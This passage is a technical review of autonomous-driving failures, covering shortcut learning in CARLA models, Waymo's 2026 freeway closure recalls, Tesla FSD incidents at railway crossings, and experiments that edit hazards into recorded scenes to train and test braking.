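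CARLA's roadworks have a large warning sign in front of a group of cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left the sign in the lane, the model planned to drive on as if the road were clear. When they moved the whole obstacle to the opposite lane, the model swerved anyway. It had learned to change lanes when cones appear, regardless of whether anything was in the way. Fail2Drive later confirmed this in closed-loop tests. PlanT's combined score fell from 100 to 0 without the cones, and a single mailbox on the centre line triggered a full evasive manoeuvre.

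TransFuser++ depends on the sign instead. Its score fell from 33.15 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign. Both models learned from recordings of the same rule-based driver, PDM-Lite. If the sign and the cones always appear together in those recordings, a model can use either as a shortcut. The models may have learned different cues because they use different inputs. Inspecting the dataset would have shown that a shortcut was possible, but not which one a given model would learn.

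Another shortcut, using the car's angle as a sign that the road is free, could matter for freeway entry. *PlanT 2.0* took scenes with an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic, where the car should wait, and turned the car by increasing angles. At 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming cars were still there. PDM-Lite begins to turn only when the road is free, so in its recordings a turned car always has a free road. A careful driver on a ramp likewise moves across only when there is a gap. A model trained on such merges might keep going once its car is at an angle, even if a lorry has since filled the gap. *PlanT 2.0* didn't test this on a ramp.

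Some of the same researchers had earlier traced similar problems to the driver recorded in the training data. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained TransFuser++ on PDM-Lite's driving. The model pulled into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks and planned its return while the cones were in the camera image. Once they left the image, it stayed in the oncoming lane, although the lidar still registered them.

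The researchers then changed one thing in the training data instead of the scene. PDM-Lite has perfect information, so it slowed down for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked cars. The researchers adjusted it to brake later and harder, once the pedestrian was in view. Models trained on the new recordings had about a quarter as many collisions with pedestrians, while PDM-Lite's own collision rate stayed the same. The original recordings covered the situation, but they showed PDM-Lite reacting to pedestrians the model's sensors couldn't detect.

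They also found a problem with giving frequent outputs less weight in training, a common remedy for rare cases. Removing these weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85. The most frequent output was a target speed of zero, so the weights reduced the influence of sudden stops for pedestrians as well as long waits at red lights. A railway crossing would raise the same problem. Waiting a minute at a lowered gate and stopping briefly behind a queue at an open crossing have the same target speed, so developers would need to weight examples by situation rather than by target speed.

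### Merging scores in Bench2Drive

Fail2Drive has no scenario for freeway entry. The closest figure from CARLA is Bench2Drive's merging score. Bench2Drive has five short routes for each of 44 scenarios and groups the scenarios by skill. *iPad* (2025) defines a skill's score as the average success rate over its scenarios. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) lists highway merging among the situations on the routes, but the merging score doesn't show freeway entry separately.

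The scores have risen quickly. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models, including UniAD at 14.10% and the best, BevAD, at 71.67%. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.75% for the AgentMoT system and 54.01% for SimLingo. On a newer set of routes, AgentMoT scores 73.44% and SimLingo 60.94%. AgentMoT's scores don't come from a neural network alone, because the system can also use programmed skills for negotiating traffic. In tests by Zimmerlin and colleagues, PDM-Lite, which has perfect information, scored 88.75% on the older routes.

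But these systems were trained on merging. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Bench2Drive's official training set as 10,000 short clips that cover 44 interactive scenarios in 12 towns. Many recent models use PDM-Lite's recordings instead, but the set Zimmerlin and colleagues built also includes the full range of CARLA scenarios. They call Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark because the test towns also appear in the training data. *ROSE-Drive* confirms that the newer routes use the same 44 types of interaction.

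A merging score of 78.75% therefore measures how well a system merges after training on many examples, not how well it would merge without them. Developers could test that by removing every merging scenario from the training data, retraining the system, and running the same routes again.

Passing the merging routes also seems to require little perception of traffic behind the car. BLUE, which has only a front camera and can't see a car directly behind it, passes 61.44% of them, while HiP-AD, which has six cameras, passes 50.00%. In the earlier freeway example, the car that mattered was 85 metres back. Even PlanT 2.0, which is given a perfect object list, receives no objects more than 50 metres behind it.

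### Whether the failures belong to the simulator

CARLA has few kinds of obstacle, and its standard scenarios arrange them in much the same way every time. A sceptic can argue that a network trained there learns a handful of templates because it sees little else, whereas a company's fleet records a huge variety of obstacles. *PlanT 2.0* partly supports this argument, attributing many of the failures to the lack of variety in obstacles and in the recorded driver's manoeuvres, and noting that some may be specific to CARLA.

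Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads, and they don't claim that their results carry over to real cars. They say that both scenes in a pair use the same simulator, place and traffic, so the comparison measures the effect of the change however unrealistic the images are. Many of the new obstacles also come from the same source as CARLA's originals, which makes an unfamiliar graphic style a less likely explanation for the results.

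The pairing rules out generally poor graphics as the cause, since both halves look equally artificial. Poor training data remains a possible cause because the same model drives both halves, but that is the subject of a study of coverage gaps. CARLA is useful here because anyone can check which obstacles its standard scenarios contain, and the models mostly fail on obstacles those scenarios lack. The 53.6% fall comes from models trained on a few templates, so it can't be used to estimate the fall for a car whose developer has millions of miles of recordings.

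SimLingo's result is some evidence that CARLA's narrowness isn't the whole explanation. SimLingo builds on a pretrained vision-language model, yet its combined score fell by 23.1%, more than TransFuser++'s. But its later training in CARLA may have overridden much of what it learned in pretraining.

A model trained on real roads might fail in CARLA because of the graphics and still stop at a blocked road in reality, so the claim that robustness in CARLA is necessary is too strong for such models. Testing them would take pairs of realistic images that differ in one thing, for instance camera images and edited copies.

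### A pair for the railway crossing

None of Fail2Drive's scenarios involves a railway crossing, but its method would suit one. Testers would fix the approach road, the starting speed, the weather and the other traffic, and vary only the gates and lights. The model must have trained on crossings with lowered gates, or both halves of the pair would be unfamiliar. Two states for the gates and two for the lights give four versions:

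| Gates | Lights | Correct behaviour | What a mistake would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered | Flashing | Stop at the line | The model hasn't learned to stop at crossings |
| Raised | Flashing | Stop at the line | It relies on the gates |
| Lowered | Dark | Stop at the line | It relies on the lights |
| Raised | Dark | Cross if no train is coming and there is room beyond | It stops at crossings whether or not it needs to |

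A model that misses the open crossing would still pass the last version, so testers should add a queue of cars that ends just beyond the rails. They would run the same queue again with the rails, signs and gates deleted, so that only the first run requires the car to wait further back. If $y$ is the distance at which the model stops behind that car, the effect of the crossing is

$$\Delta = y_{\text{crossing}} - y_{\text{plain road}}.$$

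A model that stops two metres behind the queue in both runs has a $\Delta$ of zero, so the crossing did not affect where it stopped. If $\Delta$ is 12 metres with the gates lowered and zero with them raised, the model depends on the lowered gates to keep clear of the crossing. Testers could then remove the signs or the rails one at a time, as Fail2Drive does with cones and warning signs, to see whether any other cue has an effect.

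The CARLA studies suggest three precautions. The simulator times some events by the tested car's speed, so a model that brakes early can change the event. The gates should therefore stay in one position for the whole run. Testers should record where the car stops as well as whether it succeeded, because of results like SimLingo's at the covered stop signs. They should also run a rule-based driver with perfect information through every version to confirm that each can be completed safely.

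The comparison with true object data suggested for hold-out tests would work here too. Testers would train a planner like PlanT 2.0 on the same recorded drives and give it the true position of the crossing and the state of its gates and lights. If that planner also stops on the tracks, better perception alone probably wouldn't help.

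## What cars on public roads have done at freeway closures and railway crossings

Nobody can repeat a scene on a public road with only one thing changed, and the company that built the car keeps most of the evidence about a failure. Two kinds of failure are still documented in enough detail to be useful. Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, and the company has had to describe those events to regulators. Teslas using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) have driven through railway gates and onto tracks, and the accounts of those events come mainly from the drivers.

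### Waymo's first year on freeways

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, who named construction and police activity among the things that can differ on freeways. He said Waymo had studied such cases deeply and made sure its system could handle them all. In the same article, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving technology, warned that miles driven at low speed don't necessarily predict what happens at high speed.

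In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a defect notice to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo reports that its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo that month, recalls signs, lights and police in the distance and says that the car sped up.

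Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 cars. In a statement carried by Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), the company called construction zones "an area of improvement". It began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It started returning to freeways on 25 June, though press reports generally date the return to July.

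Closed lanes became a problem again in the autumn, when Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars drove into a construction zone on US-101 near Burlingame. In the second, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (a "traffic break"). According to Rivers, it briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past.

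Waymo cut back its freeway driving on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then stopped freeway trips in its other cities too, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

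On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

Twelve of the thirteen failures listed for the spring fell on two days. The cars run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next will probably misread it too, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes. The thirteen failures may therefore provide only a few independent pieces of evidence. The filing doesn't give the number of separate closures the cars met. The Straits Times treats the three Burlingame entries as one incident, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places them on separate occasions.

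Whether the June repair worked can't be judged from the spring and autumn counts, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars met in each period. The spring list has 13 entries in 38 days and the autumn count has 11 in 40. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and by autumn it had a larger fleet and had added freeways in Austin.

### Failing to recognise a closure, or giving it too little weight

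Waymo says the spring failures happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It left the form's separate field for the cause of a defect empty in both the version that NHTSA received on 17 June and the July version.

The first reason is a perception failure and the second is a planning failure. For Phoenix, Waymo mentions only a perception failure, saying the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. For the Bay Area, it gives both reasons but does not say which applied to which car or what the other hazards were.

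Both reasons can be true of the same car at the same moment. Suppose, as a simplification, that a planner is deciding whether to move into the next lane to avoid a hazard. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to that lane being closed, $w$ the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and $h$ the cost of staying put near the hazard. It moves over when

$$p\,w < h.$$

Take $w = 10$ and $h = 2$. A car that estimates a 10% chance of a closure compares $pw = 1$ with $h = 2$ and drives between the cones. Better perception that raised $p$ to 0.9 would have made $pw = 9$, and a higher penalty of $w = 30$ would have made it 3. Either change would have prevented this, so engineers could reasonably blame either the perception or the penalty.

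A higher penalty can help when perception partly recognises a closure, but it does little when perception misses the closure almost completely. At $p = 0.01$, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to keep the car out. But with a penalty of 200, the car would also stay beside the hazard if it gave an open lane a 2% chance of being closed.

Waymo's cars had already recorded cones and roadworks, since construction is one of the categories the company used to search its logs for rare driving. The Bay Area failures look like the result of a new combination of familiar things. The cars may have detected every cone without representing the lane as closed. The perception system's logged output could show whether that happened, but Waymo hasn't released it.

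The company's other recalls since late 2025 show that a car can perceive something correctly and still do the wrong thing. The company says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a car on a faster road may detect a flooded lane it might be unable to cross and slow down without stopping. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in May 2026. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that the car recognised an officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and when the junction looked clear, the car set off and collided with another vehicle.

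| Situation | What went wrong, by Waymo's account | Where the failure began |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps, Phoenix | The cars didn't recognise the signs | Perception |
| Coned-off lanes, Bay Area | The cars didn't recognise the zone, gave other hazards priority, or both | Undetermined |
| Flooded lanes | The car detected the water but didn't stop | Planning |
| Officer directing traffic | The car recognised the signal but dropped it once the officer was hidden | Keeping track of the scene over time |
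| Stopped school buses | The car yielded, then moved off to avoid blocking a vehicle | Prediction and planning |

The officer's case is relevant to railway crossings because a lorry can hide a flashing light or a gate for several seconds. A system that keeps no record of what it can no longer see might then treat the crossing as open.

### What the June repair covered

In the July version of the June filing, Waymo lists changes to its software and operations. The software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows down when the car may be in one. Waymo also identifies planned closures in advance and lets its remote staff do more to help a car that has entered a zone.

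Advance information about planned closures works like a map entry, and could have kept all six Phoenix cars out because those closures had been scheduled. But a car that avoids a ramp because the operator has marked it as closed doesn't need to recognise the signs there, so a safe trip past that ramp doesn't test its perception. The car still depends on perception when nobody has reported a closure, or when workers have put the cones somewhere other than planned.

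Waymo says the new software also responds better to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Taken literally, that description doesn't cover the traffic break on Interstate 280, which consisted of police cars on an otherwise open freeway. This gap may not be why the car tried to pass, but it shows that a fix can be limited to situations much like the ones that prompted it.

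Tiền Phong reports that the cars in the October and November incidents failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Wilkins, linking to the November filing, quotes "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid". Failure to recognise closures therefore seems to have remained part of the problem after the update. By then Waymo had at least thirteen recordings of its own cars entering closed roads, so it did have some examples. They may have been too few or too similar to one another, or the fault may have been in how the system used them.

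The DMV says the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. It will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. That evidence would need to cover closures that Waymo did not use to develop the repair. Waymo told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A spokesperson, quoted by Wilkins, called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

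### The school-bus repair

Waymo had already struggled to fix a fault permanently. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. The recall covered 3,067 cars.

The cause was a conflict between the rule to stop for school buses and the rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release that reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The rule about blocking vehicles was older and had not caused this behaviour before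 the update, although the cars had already been encountering the same situation.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that stopped its cars from putting this rule ahead of waiting for the bus. The company knew of twelve traffic citations and no collisions. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency wants to identify the causes of these later reports. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

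A majority after the fix doesn't mean that the fix achieved nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and the cars then drove for about twelve months until the inquiry. If the repair multiplied the monthly rate of incidents by $r$, the share of incidents that came afterwards would be

$$\frac{12r}{12r + 2},$$

provided the cars met equally many school buses each month. This exceeds one half whenever $r$ is more than one sixth. The repair could have removed up to 83% of the incidents and most would still date from after it. School holidays reduce the later total and a growing fleet increases it, so the true threshold could be somewhat different.

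The inquiry does establish that cars with the fix kept passing school buses. Waymo had removed one cause, but the later incidents may have had another, such as a stop arm that the car didn't detect. If so, the repair corrected the original fault, and a test that replayed only the original incidents wouldn't have revealed the other one.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving at railway crossings

A robotaxi operator has records of every trip, but what the public knows about privately owned Teslas having trouble at railway crossings depends heavily on drivers who post videos or complain. NBC News collected more than 40 reports of Teslas having trouble at these crossings, according to *Gebruik jij Tesla FSD?*, an article on the Dutch car site Autoblog.nl.

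Jalopnik's *Stopping Safely At A Railroad Crossing Still Too Much* describes a March 2026 case, captured on video, in which a Tesla turned onto a road with a crossing, approached as the gates came down, and drove through them at 23 mph (37 km/h) without hesitating. The driver got clear of the tracks before the train arrived. A month later in Texas, another Tesla went through a gate just ahead of a train, and its driver had to accelerate to get off the rails.

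The most recent of these reports dates from August 2026. Lei Xing, a car journalist, was using version 14.3.7, then the newest release, when his Tesla approached a crossing with its lights flashing, a train in plain view and the train's horn sounding. The car slowed a little and then seemed about to continue, so he braked. It was travelling at about 14 km/h, a speed from which gentle braking of 3 m/s² stops a car in 2.5 metres, so it might still have stopped by itself. Sensible drivers intervene before they can find out, so the record of a supervised system contains many apparent failures that nobody can confirm.

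The cases can be sorted by what is known about the gates:

| Case | Gates | Other warnings reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, March 2026 | Coming down | None specified | The car drove through them and cleared the tracks in time |
| Texas, April 2026 | Lowered | Approaching train | The car drove through, and the driver accelerated off the tracks |
| Lei Xing's car, August 2026 | Not reported | Flashing lights, visible train, horn | The driver braked |
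| Pennsylvania, 2025 | Not reported | None specified | A train struck the car on the tracks |
| Santa Monica, January 2025 | Not reported, possibly none | Red traffic light | The driver ran the light to avoid a train |
| California, 2024 | Not reported | None specified | The car ended up on the tracks |

The Santa Monica case may have involved no gates. The city's passenger trains are light rail and run along a street for part of the route, where traffic lights control the cars. A model that has learned to treat tram rails as ordinary road surface could plausibly turn onto such tracks. None of Waymo's five recalls described here concerns rails.

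No case in the table clearly involves raised gates, but driver reports can't show how well these cars perceive a crossing with its gates up. A car that fails to detect one can usually still drive correctly, which leaves its driver nothing to report. Even if the car stops on the rails behind other traffic, the driver may not consider it a software failure unless a train comes.

The two struck gates also count against a simple version of the shortcut argument made earlier. If a network recognises crossings mainly by their lowered gates, it should do best when the gates are down, yet both cars drove through the gates. In the March case, the reason may be that moving gates are rare in the training data. If a gate takes ten seconds to come down and then stays down for a minute, a waiting car records six times as many frames of the lowered gate as of the moving one. Many of the cars that record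 the gate are already stationary, so their recordings contain few examples of braking for it. It is also possible that the cars detected the gates but their planners gave them too little weight or treated them as thin, unimportant obstacles. The videos can't show which explanation is correct.

### What federal investigators have found about Tesla

NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving in October 2025 after 58 reports. It now covers about 2.9 million cars and behavior including red-light running and driving into oncoming traffic. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal had asked the agency in September 2025 to look into railway crossings specifically. According to Autoblog.nl, the investigation was continuing in August 2026.

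An older federal investigation is further along, though it concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage at which the agency thinks a safety defect may be real and significant. The investigation covers nine crashes and 3.2 million cars. In these crashes, Tesla's system didn't detect that visibility was poor, and it didn't alert the driver until just before impact. In several, it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

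Those findings are better evidence of a perception failure than any public information about the railway crossings, because investigators examined what the system had detected. They also show a system failing without warning its driver, which is what makes a coverage gap most dangerous in a Level 2 car. Poor visibility degrades the whole image, though, so the findings may not apply to a crossing in clear daylight.

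Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes. The agency found failures both before and after updates and wasn't convinced that the updates had fixed any defect. Tesla also acknowledged that limits in its data may have led it to report too few crashes. Outsiders can check little of this because nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation are either completely redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction.

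Tesla's general position is that drivers must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any time. Jalopnik harshly criticizes the software but agrees that the driver was at fault in the March crash. This settles who is responsible in a Level 2 car, but not what the car perceived. A driver who has watched the car handle a hundred crossings may be slower to react at the next one.

### Why forty reports don't give a failure rate

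The reports prove that these failures happen, and the similarities between them make it unlikely that they are all mistakes by drivers. They can't show how often the system fails. The number of reports $N$ is

$$N = C \, q \, s,$$

where $C$ is the number of crossings that cars approach with the system on, $q$ the probability of a failure at each crossing, and $s$ the share of failures that somebody reports. Only $N$ is known, at a little over 40.

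The 40 reports are consistent with very different failure rates, as two calculations with invented inputs show. Both assume that all the reports came from one year. If the cars made 290,000 approaches a day and drivers reported 1% of failures, there would have been 4,000 failures in about 106 million approaches, or one in 26,000. If the cars made 10,000 approaches a day and drivers reported one failure in a thousand, the rate would be one in 91. Tesla could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many crossings its customers' cars pass with the system on, and how often drivers take over there.

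The same reports can't establish a coverage gap either, because neither Tesla nor Waymo has published whether its training data lacked closed freeway ramps or moving railway gates. Even if the data had plenty of examples, a learned shortcut or a badly weighted planner could cause the same failures.

### Waymo's crash statistics and the checks on them

Waymo responds to its critics by citing its overall safety record. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. It also stresses that its cars caused no collisions or injuries when they entered closed freeway lanes in October and November.

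The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company also put more cars on the road. The falling rate supports the claim that the cars are getting safer. It doesn't test the 95% figure, which depends on the human drivers and roads chosen for comparison.

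Deaths are harder to assess because they are so rare. When freeway service began, Waymo had driven about 100 million miles without a human driver, and Koopman said this was not enough to show that its cars cause fewer deaths. Some arithmetic supports him. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles, which makes about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would get through 100 million miles without a single death with probability

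$$e^{-1.25} \approx 0.29.$$

Even a perfect record over that distance would have been weak evidence. It takes about 240 million miles without a death to bring this probability down to 5%. Waymo's fleet has driven further since then, but Koopman also pointed out that the company often changes its software, so older miles may not predict how the current version will drive. The school-bus failure, for example, appeared with a single release.

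The statistics are compatible with the incidents because rare situations barely affect an average. If closed freeway lanes made up 0.01% of a fleet's miles and the crash rate per mile there were a hundred times the rate elsewhere, they would raise the overall crash rate by only about 1%. A company can therefore truthfully report an excellent average while its cars are unfit for one kind of road, and a regulator can reasonably ban them from that road without disputing the average.

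Crash counts leave out any entry into a closed lane that doesn't end in a collision. As Waymo says, the eleven autumn entries harmed nobody, but eleven is too few to show that such entries are safe. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of eleven in a row without one. Several of the entries happened on the same day, so they may be even weaker evidence of safety.

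## Whether more data, pretraining or simulated practice closes the gap

Waymo already had recordings of its cars driving into closed roads when it updated its software in June 2026, yet its cars entered closed freeway lanes again that autumn. A remedy can work on scenes like the ones it adds to training and fail on others. To judge a remedy, we need to know what its developers added, what they tested, and whether the additions included the kind of situation they tested.

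### Editing hazards into recorded scenes

If nobody has recorded a hazard, developers can add it to recordings they already have. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into 4,273 real scenes from NAVSIM and an Nvidia dataset. They placed each object where the car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the recording, so a car that drove as recorded would hit it. The edits changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so each edited scene can be compared directly with its original.

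Each model planned a path for both versions, and the researchers scored both plans against the inserted object:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{plan made with the object visible}) - P(\text{plan made without it}).$$

Here $P$ is the share of plans that avoid an at-fault collision and, in the NAVSIM scenes, also stay on the road. A model that ignores the object has a $\Delta P$ of zero.

All six models tested build on networks pretrained either on images and text or on video. Four of them hardly reacted to a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, with a $\Delta P$ between 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 reached 35.7 points on the Nvidia scenes, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. An ordinary detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so they weren't hard to see.

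The researchers then tried to train ReCogDrive, one of the weak models, to brake. Their training set, ReactTrain, has 11,742 scenes with an object in the car's path and another 11,742 with the same objects beside the path. In the second half, the car should drive on as it did in the original recording. Without those scenes, the model could have learned to brake at any trace of image editing.

No human driver had ever reacted to these objects, so the researchers calculated the right response. The car keeps to its recorded path and brakes at a constant rate, aiming to stop one metre before the object:

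$$a = \min\left(\frac{v_0^2}{2\,\Delta s},\; 8\ \text{m/s}^2\right),$$

where $v_0$ is its speed and $\Delta s$ the distance to the stopping point. At 8 m/s (29 km/h), an object two seconds away is 16 metres ahead, and the car has to brake at 2.1 m/s². If the object is half a second away, the formula would require 10.7 m/s², more than a passenger car can usually manage. At the 8 m/s² limit the car comes to rest just as it reaches the object.

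Training changed only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, left its pretrained vision-language model alone, and took 276 update steps.

| Test | Before ReactTrain | After |
|---|---|---|
| The same three object types in new scenes | $\Delta P$ of 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Standing animals, which ReactTrain lacks | $\Delta P$ of 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Unedited images of a stopped car ahead | 6.8% of plans safe | 54.2% |
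| Ordinary NAVSIM driving | PDM score of 86.2 | 86.0 |

The test with unedited images changed only the speed reported to the model, so that a stopped car 5 to 15 metres ahead became an imminent hazard. The result rules out editing artefacts as the cause of the braking. But ReactTrain already contained stationary cars, so the real test of an unseen kind of object is the animals, where the gain was about two thirds of the gain on familiar objects. ReCogDrive's vision-language model had probably seen plenty of animals in its pretraining. It seems to have lacked a link between something standing in the way and hard braking, and the link it learned in training carried over to animals.

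### Many situations, few behaviours

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the set of rare situations is open-ended, while the set of behaviours they require, such as emergency braking, is much smaller. Developers could then train on examples of the behaviours and rely on the pretrained network to recognise the situations. Fail2Drive's results fit this view, since the models' performance fell far more when a changed route required an unfamiliar behaviour than when it required slowing or stopping.

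However, the experiment taught one behaviour, at speeds up to 40 km/h, and scored single plans without letting the car drive. Merging is a harder case for the claim. It also involves few possible behaviours, since a car can speed up into a gap, slow down and join behind the next car, or give up before the lane ends. But to choose between them, the car must know the distance and closing speed of the cars behind, and the wrong choice can make the next decision harder. For example, a car that stops at the end of the ramp then has to detect traffic much further back.

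ReCogDrive receives only the current front-camera image, so such training could not teach it to react to a lorry coming up from behind. A model with rear cameras could learn from lorries edited into its images, but calculating the right response would take more work than for a pedestrian. Any stop short of a pedestrian is safe, but a merging car has to fit between vehicles that may respond by speeding up or making room.

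The method suits a closed ramp better. Cones across the ramp could serve as the hazard and cones along its edge as the harmless version, which would teach the model that the arrangement of the cones matters. The developers would also have to calculate a different path that keeps the car off the ramp, because ReactTrain changes only the speed along the recorded path.

At the open railway crossing with a queue beyond it, braking is right, but ReactTrain's stopping rule is wrong because one metre behind the last car may be on the rails. The model has to stop before an empty stretch of road, and the right stopping point depends on where the crossing is. Examples of braking can't supply that information if perception doesn't represent the crossing.

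### Pretraining on images and text

Pretraining on web images probably exposes a network to railway gates, fallen trees and ambulances before it learns to drive. Wagner and colleagues tested whether such pretraining helps on KITScenes LongTail, without first training any model on that dataset. Their score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for a smooth path like the expert's. A safe path that does not follow the driving instruction scores at most 4.

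| Model | Type | Mean score | Mean distance from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | Driving model that predicts future images | 2.74 | 17.67 m |
| AutoVLA | Driving model that writes out its reasoning | 3.13 | 22.12 m |
| UniAD | End-to-end model without written reasoning | 3.29 | 10.90 m |
| DMAD | End-to-end model without written reasoning | 3.52 | 10.04 m |
| OneVL | Driving model that writes out its reasoning | 3.91 | 3.70 m |
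| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose model | 4.05 | 4.01 m |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose model | 4.18 | 4.31 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving model that writes out its reasoning | 4.69 | 3.30 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model that writes out its reasoning | 5.06 | 2.51 m |

The reasoning models, except AutoVLA, scored higher than the others. The two Alpamayo scores are more credible than a developer's own figures would be, because they come from researchers outside Nvidia. The general-purpose models are arguably the most striking, since they outscored UniAD without any training specifically for driving.

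The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because the models also differ in size and in the driving data they were trained on. UniAD was trained on images from a different car's cameras, which may have lowered its score here. Outsiders also can't check which of these situations were already in the models' training data. The scenes are rare in nuScenes, but they may not be new to a model trained on much of the web.

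The study's main finding is that the models' written reasoning often doesn't match the paths they plan. The study used a small text classifier to convert each model's reasoning into steering and speed actions, then compared these with the model's planned path. All the stated actions matched the path in only 3% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model. For Alpamayo 2, the best planner, the figure was 14%.

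Wagner and colleagues tested whether the models' text or their planned paths described better driving by simulating the written actions with a simple model of a car's motion. Scores rose for eight of ten models, so their text described better driving than their planned paths did. Scores fell by almost 0.4 for the two Alpamayo models. Removing the reasoning changed the scores of the four driving models by between −0.06 and +0.16, so Alpamayo's performance in unusual scenes hardly depends on its written reasoning.

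*ReactBench-AD* found the same disconnection in an emergency. When a pedestrian appeared in the path, the text from both Alpamayo models usually called for slowing or stopping, yet most of their plans still hit the pedestrian. The models made a different error with inserted stationary cars. Their text described the cars as stationary in only 33% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24% for Alpamayo 2, possibly because cars ahead are usually moving in the training data. At a railway crossing, the same error could lead a car to stop on the tracks behind a queue.

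The benefit of pretraining can also fade during later training. ReCogDrive first teaches its vision-language model about driving scenes, then trains it to imitate human paths, and finally uses reinforcement learning to raise its PDM score. Across the three stages, the score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while $\Delta P$ at speeds below 20 km/h for a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The first two stages also used different components to produce the path, which may explain part of the first fall. Still, the pattern fits SimLingo, which lost more than TransFuser++ on Fail2Drive's changed routes despite its language pretraining.

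### Practice by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. Theodoridis and colleagues checked this before they built ReactTrain. They had ReCogDrive propose 32 paths for each of 300 edited scenes and used a common training rule that compares each path's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i \propto r_i - \bar r.$$

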